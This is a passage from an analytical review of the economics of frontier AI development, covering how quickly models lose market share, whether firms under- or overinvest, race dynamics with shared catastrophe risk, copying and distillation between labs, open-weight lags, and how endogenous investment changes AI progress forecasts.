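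To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues needed a comparison group of models whose appeal to customers stayed constant, so they chose versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices. Relative to this group, rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, and the developer's own newer versions took most of the rest. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer, its own newer versions account for about a third of the loss, but rivals' versions are still the main cause.

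The estimate is based on only 28 versions and depends on the comparison group. The rivals' share ranges from 76 to 90 percent with a minimum age between 12 and 45 weeks, but falls to 53 percent with a minimum of a year. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, so models probably keep business customers longer elsewhere.

The speed of the decline follows from a formula:

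yearly decline in log share = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's market share, and g is the yearly growth of rivals' capability. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely models' scores vary. They estimate θ at 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. Rivals improve by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version has 1.6 percent of the market. The formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78, which corresponds to a fall of 94 percent in a year.

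The formula also explains why models lose some markets faster than others. A frontier version loses half of its share of programming use in 9 weeks, but takes 29 weeks to lose half of its share in role-play, where customers respond less to capability. Across twelve uses, the predictions are close to the measured declines on average, but they fail for translation, where the formula predicts a clear decline and the data show none.

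A short commercial life makes a model much less valuable to the firm that trained it. With a 10 percent discount rate and no market growth, a frontier version's lifetime revenue is worth only about 0.4 years of revenue at its fourth-week rate, compared with ten years if it kept its market share forever. At more realistic growth rates and a 60 percent profit margin before development costs, a model that cost $1 billion to train must earn revenue at a rate of about $3 billion a year within a month of launch to recover that cost.

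Yet a firm that stops investing loses even more. By the same formula, if a developer with 27 percent of the market stopped releasing models, it would have about an eighth of that share left after a year. The knowledge gained from one model also helps a developer build the next. Rivals close only 40 to 50 percent of a leader's advantage in a year, so the knowledge behind a model keeps its value much longer than the model itself.

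Rivals' progress can still discourage investment at the margin. An improvement raises a developer's sales by a certain percentage, so it adds less when rivals have already taken many of its customers. Zhang and colleagues show that, at fixed prices, a better rival lowers the value of further improvement for any version with less than 68 percent of the market. Every version in the data they used to estimate demand had a smaller share than that.

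### Too little investment or too much?

A firm that improves its model takes some customers from rivals. Economists call this part of its gain business stealing, because the rivals lose what the firm wins. On its own, business stealing would lead firms to invest more than is best for society. But customers also benefit from better models without paying the full value of the improvement, and firms ignore the unpaid part when they decide how much to invest.

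Zhang and colleagues find that the unpaid benefit is larger than business stealing, which amounts to 74 cents for each dollar of unpaid benefit, so firms invest too little. The difference comes from what they call the outside option, which includes free services and many small models. Their model treats it as a freely available alternative sold at cost. Customers who leave it for a better model benefit, and no rival loses profit because sales at cost earn none.

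The result relies on two strong assumptions: an improved model draws customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's market share, and firms set each version's launch price to maximise its profit given their rivals' prices. Under these assumptions, business stealing is always smaller than the unpaid benefit as long as anyone uses the outside option. The data therefore determine how much firms underinvest, but couldn't have shown that they overinvest.

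Zhang and colleagues also drop the pricing assumption and use estimates of profit margins and price sensitivity instead. Business stealing then comes to between 15 and 89 cents per dollar of unpaid benefit, so the conclusion holds. But price sensitivity is hard to estimate from these data. Their main estimate is so low that firms could earn more by raising prices, which suggests the estimate is wrong.

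The calculation also takes rivals' investment plans as given. It counts only the profits of AI firms, the benefits to their customers and the cost of compute, so it leaves out any danger that faster development poses to others.

### A race with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on the danger of AI development and leaves out benefits to customers. It models three AI labs developing their systems from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on research. Reaching the second point earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

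| Case | Share of compute for research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 | 12 percent |
| One rule for all labs, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 percent | 30 | 47 percent |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06 percent | 69 | 6 percent |

The race is fast because a lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from delay but removes only part of the danger. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent coming from getting the money sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the risk that all three would remove together. It will therefore accept another month only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the total risk by 3 × 2.75 = 8.25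 percent. (Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when it is small.) If a common rule delayed all three labs, their odds of winning would not change, so a cut of 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the month.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project instead of predicting them. He assumes that labs put half of their compute into research, then sets the importance of speed so that racing labs would behave this way. For that to happen, a year's head start has to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how strong the competitive motive would have to be to explain such a race, but provides no evidence that it is that strong. Starting from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk from racing, compared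 with 65 percent in the main case (both figures are averages over two ways of calculating the share).

In Gan's model, each lab devotes more of its compute to research when it has more rivals. The share is 11 percent with two labs, 50 percent with three, and 95 percent with four, the most the model allows. In Loury's model, by contrast, each firm spends less when a third or fourth joins. The models differ partly because Gan's labs don't have to pay for research. Each new lab arrives with its own compute and loses nothing by moving it from customers to research, because the model doesn't count revenue earned during the race.

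One lab's restraint helps only a little. If one of the three adopted the 0.06 percent share on its own, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. A White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab has the same reason to race as before.

Even a large cut in research by all the labs causes little delay. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent moves the finish from 18 months to 22. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving the share slows research by only 29 percent at first. The labs' compute also doubles every six months whatever they do, which soon offsets much of the loss. The 69-month path therefore requires the labs to give up almost all research.

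Compute growth is exogenous here, so rivalry affects how labs divide their chips but not how many they buy. If compute stayed constant and the race still took 18 months at the 50 percent share, halving that share would extend the race to about 25 months. A common rule might therefore slow progress more than Gan calculates if labs that no longer had to race also bought fewer chips.

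## Does copying between rivals lower the return to research?

AI firms compete for customers, but they also learn from each other. A firm can hire a competitor's researchers, read its papers or work out from its products what must have changed. These spillovers let several firms use each discovery, so the industry gets more out of it. But the firm that made the discovery keeps its lead for less time, so it earns less and has less reason to pay for the next one.

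### An example with two firms

Suppose two identical firms look for different improvements to their algorithms. The first improvement a firm finds in a year costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on. Every improvement a firm uses, whether its own or copied, earns it $100 million. Every improvement its rival uses costs the firm $60 million in lost business. Copying is free, and each firm treats the other's research as fixed. The copying rate, c, is the share of a firm's discoveries that its rival gets to use.

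One more discovery then brings a firm 100 − 60c million dollars, so the firm stops after 100 − 60c discoveries. It also uses a share c of its rival's discoveries, for a total of (1 + c)(100 − 60c) improvements.

| Copying rate | Discoveries per firm | Improvements each firm uses | Research spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 | 100 | $5.1 billion |
| 25 percent | 85 | 106 | $3.7 billion |
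| 50 percent | 70 | 105 | $2.5 billion |
| 75 percent | 55 | 96 | $1.5 billion |
| 100 percent | 40 | 80 | $0.8 billion |

Progress is fastest when firms copy a third of each other's discoveries. When they copy more than two thirds, progress is slower than with no copying. But improvements per dollar keep rising as copying increases, and with full copying they are about five times as high as with none, so an analyst who measured only productivity would miss the fall in progress. Research looks more productive partly because firms share results and partly because they no longer pay for the most expensive discoveries.

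The result depends on how much a firm loses from each improvement a rival makes. If the loss were only $30 million, more copying would always speed up progress, but if it were $100 million, any copying would slow progress down. The example leaves out the chance that a copied idea leads to new ones, which would favor copying.

Firms copy most good ideas sooner or later, so how quickly they copy matters more than what share they copy. If an improvement is useful for a year and a rival needs four months to copy it, the rival has it for two thirds of its useful life. In the example, the two effects cancel out at exactly that fraction.

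### How far behind are the followers?

The best-measured followers are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their lag behind the best closed models is only a rough guide to the speed of copying, because open-weight developers also do their own research and usually have less compute.

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Raschka (2026) makes a similar comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The UK's AI Security Institute covers cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and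 Barry describes a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December | Raschka | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one on the same day | Raschka | 6 months |
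| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the differences come from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is compared with. A lag also grows by a day every day until the next release. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

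The gap between public and private benchmarks is more worrying. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The true lag in general capability is therefore probably longer than the headline estimates of three or four months. The newsletter Interconnects also doubts that the Artificial Analysis index represents the frontier well, but expects open models to stay close in coding, where public data are plentiful and results are easy to check.

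Followers may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026, was less far behind in cybersecurity. Overall it matched a closed model from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it matched one from February 2026. Task length seems to matter more. AISI's long simulation takes a human expert about 20 hours, and a model that handles each technique well may still fail over 32 steps. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

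The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier gains 15 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. At 29 points a year, the recent pace at Anthropic, the same lag is a gap of almost 10 points.

### Distillation and other ways to catch up

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. At 4.5 index points per doubling, a tenfold difference in training compute should produce a 15-point gap. Epoch AI measured an average gap of only 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026.

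Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how firms with less compute keep up. They can reconstruct a rival's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several firms released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Just knowing that something works can also persuade a rival to invest in it.

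But reconstruction takes experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from experimenting. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favors followers more because they can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. The table shows the results when DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.

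| Model | Parameters in use | Mathematics problems solved | Graduate-level science questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97 percent | 72 percent |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94 percent | 62 percent |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 93 percent | 49 percent |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 84 percent | 34 percent |

Even the small model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics, but it kept less than half of R1's score on science. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by several times, but not by ten. If it cut compute by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 3.3-fold, or about 8 index points. This matches the measured gap partly by luck, since the tenfold figure is for total compute at particular firms, but it shows that distillation could explain much, though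 not all, of the catch-up.

American security agencies give distillation a larger role. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions to save money. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but call these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

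Moonshot had already rejected this explanation for its earlier Kimi K3 model. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) reports that a company representative credited original changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic and others had tightened their defenses against distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly attributes Z.ai's success to the firm being very good at building models and having done so for longer than almost anyone.

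Neither side's evidence is conclusive. A new architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because a firm can design its own network and still train it on a rival's outputs. Moonshot could also have collected data before the defenses improved. The volume of extracted text, meanwhile, doesn't show how much it helped. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, but a model that must perform well in many environments also needs large-scale trial-and-error training, which its developer must pay for. A better test would be whether the lag grows over several generations of models if the defenses remain effective.

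### Secrecy

A leader can protect its advantage by revealing less. Epoch AI notes that leading firms sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Among open developers, Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases, and in 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed before saying that it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu, by contrast, moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1.

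Developers sometimes hold a model back for reasons other than competition. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that trusted defenders had used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. They also reported, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too. Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

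Five months is within the usual range of lags, so limiting access to Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have delayed followers much. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber capability, that same April.

It is harder to establish whether firms publish less research than they used to, but disclosure about training is clearly patchy. Epoch AI's model data include compute estimates for GPT-4 and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some recent open models also lack estimates.

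Secrecy makes firms repeat each other's work. Suppose two firms each run 100 experiments a year. If they share results, they can avoid overlap, and both learn from 200 experiments. If they keep their results secret and 40 of each firm's experiments duplicate the other's, the industry produces only 160 distinct results, and each firm knows just 100 of them. Secrecy therefore lowers research productivity, although it may encourage both firms to spend more by letting them hold a lead for longer.

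Leading firms still follow the academic literature and can use its ideas without publishing their own, so academics may spend years rediscovering what firms already know. Outside researchers also need access to a model's weights for some safety research.

### Do cheaper models catch up anyway?

Followers may not need to copy any particular model if the benefits of scale fade. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

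They use a scaling law in which the avoidable error in predicting text is proportional to compute^(−0.155). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this error by about 30 percent. At first the leader pulls ahead. Later both errors are so small that cutting them further makes little difference, and the gap closes. The next table applies their formula, starting from an avoidable error of 0.85. The last column assumes instead that only part of algorithmic progress spreads and that the follower's algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year.

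| Years | Leader's budget relative to follower's | Gap in error if all algorithmic progress spreads | Gap if only part of it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Secrecy more than doubles the gap after ten years but doesn't stop it from closing eventually. The historical evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have converged with the best models overall. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough measure of compute, and the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

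A year later, the same research group revisited the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that convergence depends on how one measures performance. The gap always disappears in the long run if the score has a maximum, as a percentage does. If it has no maximum, the gap disappears only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given fairly regular growth).

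A follower's model can approach the leader's in success rate per step while falling further behind in the length of task it can finish. Suppose tasks consist of independent steps, and the follower fails at 1 percent of steps and the leader at 0.1 percent. Their success rates per step differ by 0.9 percentage points, but the follower has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the leader one of 693. If the error rates later fall to 0.1 and 0.001 percent, the difference per step shrinks to 0.1 points, while the task lengths grow to 693 and about 69,000 steps.

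The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves like task length in this respect. It rises by about 4.5 points per doubling of compute, so a leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year widens its lead over a follower with a fixed budget by roughly 8 points a year.

The right measure depends on what users value. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess engine is worth little to someone who only wants to win against people. But a company that wants an AI system to work alone for weeks will keep paying for longer tasks. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a lead in compute lasts only in the second kind of market, which affects the incentive to invest. Where customers choose the best model available, even a tiny lead can be valuable. Zhang and colleagues found that new versions quickly take revenue from old ones on OpenRouter, which suggests that much of today's market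 works this way.

### What a fixed rate of algorithmic progress leaves out

In many models, the whole industry shares one level of algorithmic efficiency, which grows at a fixed rate. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, use a 2.8-fold yearly gain. Such a model cannot represent a change in copying, because efficiency grows just as fast whether firms publish everything, hide everything or cut their research in half.

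A model that includes copying needs a separate efficiency level for each firm. The follower's progress could then have two sources:

growth of follower's A = growth from its own research + κ × (log of leader's A − log of follower's A)

Here κ (kappa) measures how quickly ideas spread. Suppose the leader's algorithms improve threefold a year, while the follower's own research would sustain only a 1.5-fold gain. The follower falls further behind until copying makes up the difference, after which its algorithms also improve threefold a year. If κ is 1.9, the gap settles at four months. If secrecy halves κ, the gap settles at eight months, but the follower still ends up improving as fast as the leader.

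Copying therefore distorts estimates of the return to research. An analyst who credited the follower's entire threefold gain to its own research would overstate its r by a factor of 2.7. In data from the whole industry, the problem is that r reflects both how hard discoveries are to make and how widely firms share them. More secrecy would lower measured r for a while, just as more duplicated work would.

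The model also needs an equation for the leader's research spending, which should depend on how long the firm expects its lead to last and how much customers will pay for it. Lag estimates help constrain κ, but they don't show how much the leader would cut research spending if its lead shrank from six months to three. Without that number, a modeller can predict that blocking distillation would leave followers further behind, but not whether it would speed up or slow down the whole industry.

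## How do forecasts change when investment is chosen inside the model?

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much firms will spend on chips and research, but most forecasters assume a path for that spending without explaining it. If investors respond to what AI can do, projected spending should change whenever the forecast does. Better AI could attract more money and speed up progress further, while disappointing returns, more expensive chips or higher interest rates could reduce investment and slow progress.

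Four models treat the response of investment differently. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, simulates how long AI would take to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. GATE, Epoch AI's simulation, covers the whole world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, will arrive and how soon superintelligence will follow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. METR measures that length by how long the tasks take people.

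| Model | Set from outside | Determined inside the model | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | How fast investors raise AI spending | Software and hardware progress, automation, output | 3 years from 20 to 100 percent automation |
| GATE (2025) | Returns to research, compute needed for full automation | Spending on chips and research, automation, output | World economy grows 23 percent in 2027 |
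| AI Futures Model (2025) | Compute, number of human researchers | AI's contribution to software research | Full automation of coding in 2032 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Compute | Algorithmic progress, time horizon | One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |

### Investment as an assumption

Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, calculations per dollar, and dollars spent. His best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent of them.

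In a simple version of the model, where AI does not speed up research, crossing this gap takes about 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail, with extra bottlenecks, lengthens that to 12 years. Once AI also automates research and raises output, the time falls by more than half, to 5 years. The median is 3 years when the inputs vary at random, partly because many of those simulations start with a smaller gap.

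Spending responds only in part in Davidson's model. He lists the economic loop in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, but he sets by assumption how quickly investors raise their spending once they recognise AI's potential. He acknowledges that this is a significant weakness, because firms that capture little of the value they create might not be able to raise the money. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he says that demand could push chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, but he didn't analyse the size of this effect.

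With Davidson's original input assumptions, the model predicted AI that could do virtually all cognitive tasks by 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and newer data move the predicted date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How GATE chooses investment

GATE replaces the assumed investment path with the choices of an imaginary planner, who spends part of the world's output on chips and research. Software research improves every chip already in use, while hardware research improves only the chips the planner buys afterwards. About 30 percent of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

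The planner then divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first new gains in automation, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. The compute used to run AI systems determines how many "digital workers" do each automated task. More of it can also make up for a smaller training run, within limits. In one example, using 100 times as much compute to run a model has the same effect on its abilities as training it with 10 times as much.

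Digital workers and people together produce the economy's output. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 in the default version. Higher output gives the planner more to invest, and the loop repeats.

Each extra dollar spent on chips reduces consumption today by a dollar. The planner invests that dollar only if it adds enough to later consumption, after allowing for impatience and the smaller benefit that richer people get from another dollar. Investment therefore rises when the planner expects high returns from automation.

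Adjustment costs act as a brake. Let x be the new chips that the planner adds in a year, as a share of the existing stock. Their cost, relative to what they would cost without supply problems, is

cost multiplier = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where a and χ (chi) determine how quickly costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If χ is 3 and a is 1, adding 10 percent to the stock costs 10 percent extra, but doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the normal amount, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. At the point where the stock doubles, these values imply a supply elasticity of 1, which lies between the rough estimates of 0.5 and 1.9 from the 2026 rise in chip rents. The planner can save money by spreading an expansion over several years, though automation then arrives later.

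### What GATE predicts

The planner chooses to invest far more than anyone does today. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was $500 billion.

The main reason is the value of labor. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of their work at little cost, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth roughly $25 trillion.

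Growth also speeds up well before full automation. It can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. With GATE's median settings, AI can do all cognitive work by 2034. Potlogea and Ho consider the forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they describe three optional settings that make the model less aggressive.

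One setting makes the planner undervalue research, but initial investment barely changes even when the planner sees only a tenth of each research dollar's effect. A second setting adds uncertainty. If the planner thinks there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, initial investment falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. A third prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three settings, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

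GATE's forecast is faster when investment is chosen inside the model, because its planner spends much more than real investors do. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the difference. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will soon do physical work, or be slow to believe in something so unusual. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to doubt GATE's account of how investors decide, since the model was wrong by a factor of about 50 on the quantity it was meant to explain. Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's results as its own forecasts and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

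### No rivals and no surprises

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE for distinguishing software improvements from hardware upgrades but considers the single planner a limitation. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may invest too much to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits, a motive that a planner without rivals doesn't have. Users can change how strongly the planner values research, but they have to choose the size of the change themselves.

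Golub also doubts that firms do too little AI research, because they ignore both the dangers and the benefits it creates for others. And he objects to the fixed elasticity of substitution. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals may later supervise or replace them, so it could go from raising the value of their work to lowering it. He thinks such changes could significantly alter GATE's predictions, but they could shift them in either direction.

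Another problem is that the planner in GATE's default version knows exactly how much compute each step of automation will take. With the uncertainty setting, the planner thinks automation might stall, but it never does in the simulation, and the planner becomes more confident each time automation passes a point where it could have stalled. Investors can therefore be too cautious but never too optimistic, which means the model can't produce a bubble or a crash.

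In GATE, training also stops being useful once AI can do every task with the minimum possible compute. Until then, a larger training run lets AI do more tasks and reduces the compute needed to run it on the hardest ones. In reality, developers would probably go on to train systems that do the same tasks better than any person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader version of this objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thinks GATE is better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for new chip factories. But as far as he can tell, its assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman performance, which he considers a fatal flaw. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he expected. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but the equations support his objection. Research progress in GATE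 depends on how many dollars the planner spends, not on how good AI researchers are, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho accept that software can't improve explosively in GATE unless the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent a year.

Potlogea and Ho reply that critics object to GATE from both directions. Sceptics object that it leaves out market power and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers object that it leaves out self-improving software. Potlogea and Ho therefore recommend moderate confidence that AI will greatly speed up growth. They are also wary of adding more constraints that slow growth, because a modeller who keeps adding them until the results look sensible may be building in the expected answer. The warning is fair, but the opposing errors don't cancel out. Market power and slow adoption would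 mostly delay growth in the next few years, while superhuman AI would matter most after full automation, so GATE's growth forecasts could be too fast at first and too slow later.

### Research that responds while investment doesn't

The AI Futures Model has a strong technological feedback loop but no economic one. AI first speeds up coding, then gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the developers call research taste. Compute and the number of human researchers follow preset paths, and their growth slows as the industry reaches limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In the model, AI doesn't help design chips, build factories or enlarge the economy.

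In August 2026 the developers added revenue to the model as one of three ways to date the arrival of an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they relate the leading firm's revenue to the capability of its models and guess how much it will earn by the time it has an automated coder. In the model, a firm that earns ten times as much doesn't buy any more chips. The compute path had not changed since December 2025, and one developer, Brendan Halstead, already expected higher investment than that path was based on.

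The developers use judgment to correct for the missing feedback loops. For the December version, Eli Lifland raised the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43 to 60 percent. His main reasons were that AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that firms could switch to research that needs less compute. In three quarters of his August simulations, Halstead allowed at most two, five or ten years between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. These corrections matter most when software progress can't accelerate on its own, because the slower economic loops then have time to take effect.

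The August version also allows for the time needed to train a new model with better algorithms, which makes very fast transitions less likely.

### When compute slows, algorithms slow too

Whitfill and colleagues argue that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If they are right, a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly after 2028 but leaves algorithmic progress on its old trend will underestimate the delay in AI progress.

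In their model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Algorithms then eventually improve at r times the rate at which experimental compute grows. The time horizon depends on effective compute, with an elasticity γ (gamma). If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate,

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

In logarithms, halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an r of 0.95 for OpenAI. The table applies these values to a developer whose compute has been quadrupling every year and now doubles each year. A month in the table means 167 hours of work.

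| Case | Algorithmic progress per year | Time horizon doubles every | Time to get from one-hour to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps quadrupling | 3.7 times | 6.8 months | 4.2 years |
| Compute doubles, algorithms stay on trend | 3.7 times | 9.1 months | 5.6 years |
| Compute doubles, algorithms respond | 1.9 times | 13.6 months | 8.3 years |

The slowdown adds about a year and a half if algorithmic progress is exogenous, but about four years if it responds.

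For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assume that growth then continues at the final year's rate. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028. AI agents reach one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. If they must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after compute growth slows.

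METR's researchers had predicted a milder effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, but thought firms would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The two groups disagree about whether extra researchers can achieve much without extra experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth of compute still lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent.

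To test the model, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened slightly for the largest models. If the flattening reflects a real decline in returns, AI reaches one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. The evidence is limited because the test covered only two families and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

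Events since then raise doubts about the dates. The time horizon used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. In this model, that would require the logarithm of compute to grow 75 percent faster. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although experimental compute may explain part of it. If AI now contributes to research, the forecasts of 2029 and 2033 are both probably too late. A shortage of compute would still slow algorithmic progress as long as researchers have more ideas than they can test.

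Researchers also disagree about whether compute growth will slow so soon. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result. Investors also want to see returns before they pay for the next increase. The first trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that compute and investment will keep growing exponentially until 2030.

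### Revenue and outside money

Firms can pay for compute out of revenue or with money from investors and lenders. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for today's AI, while outside money depends on what investors expect AI to earn later.

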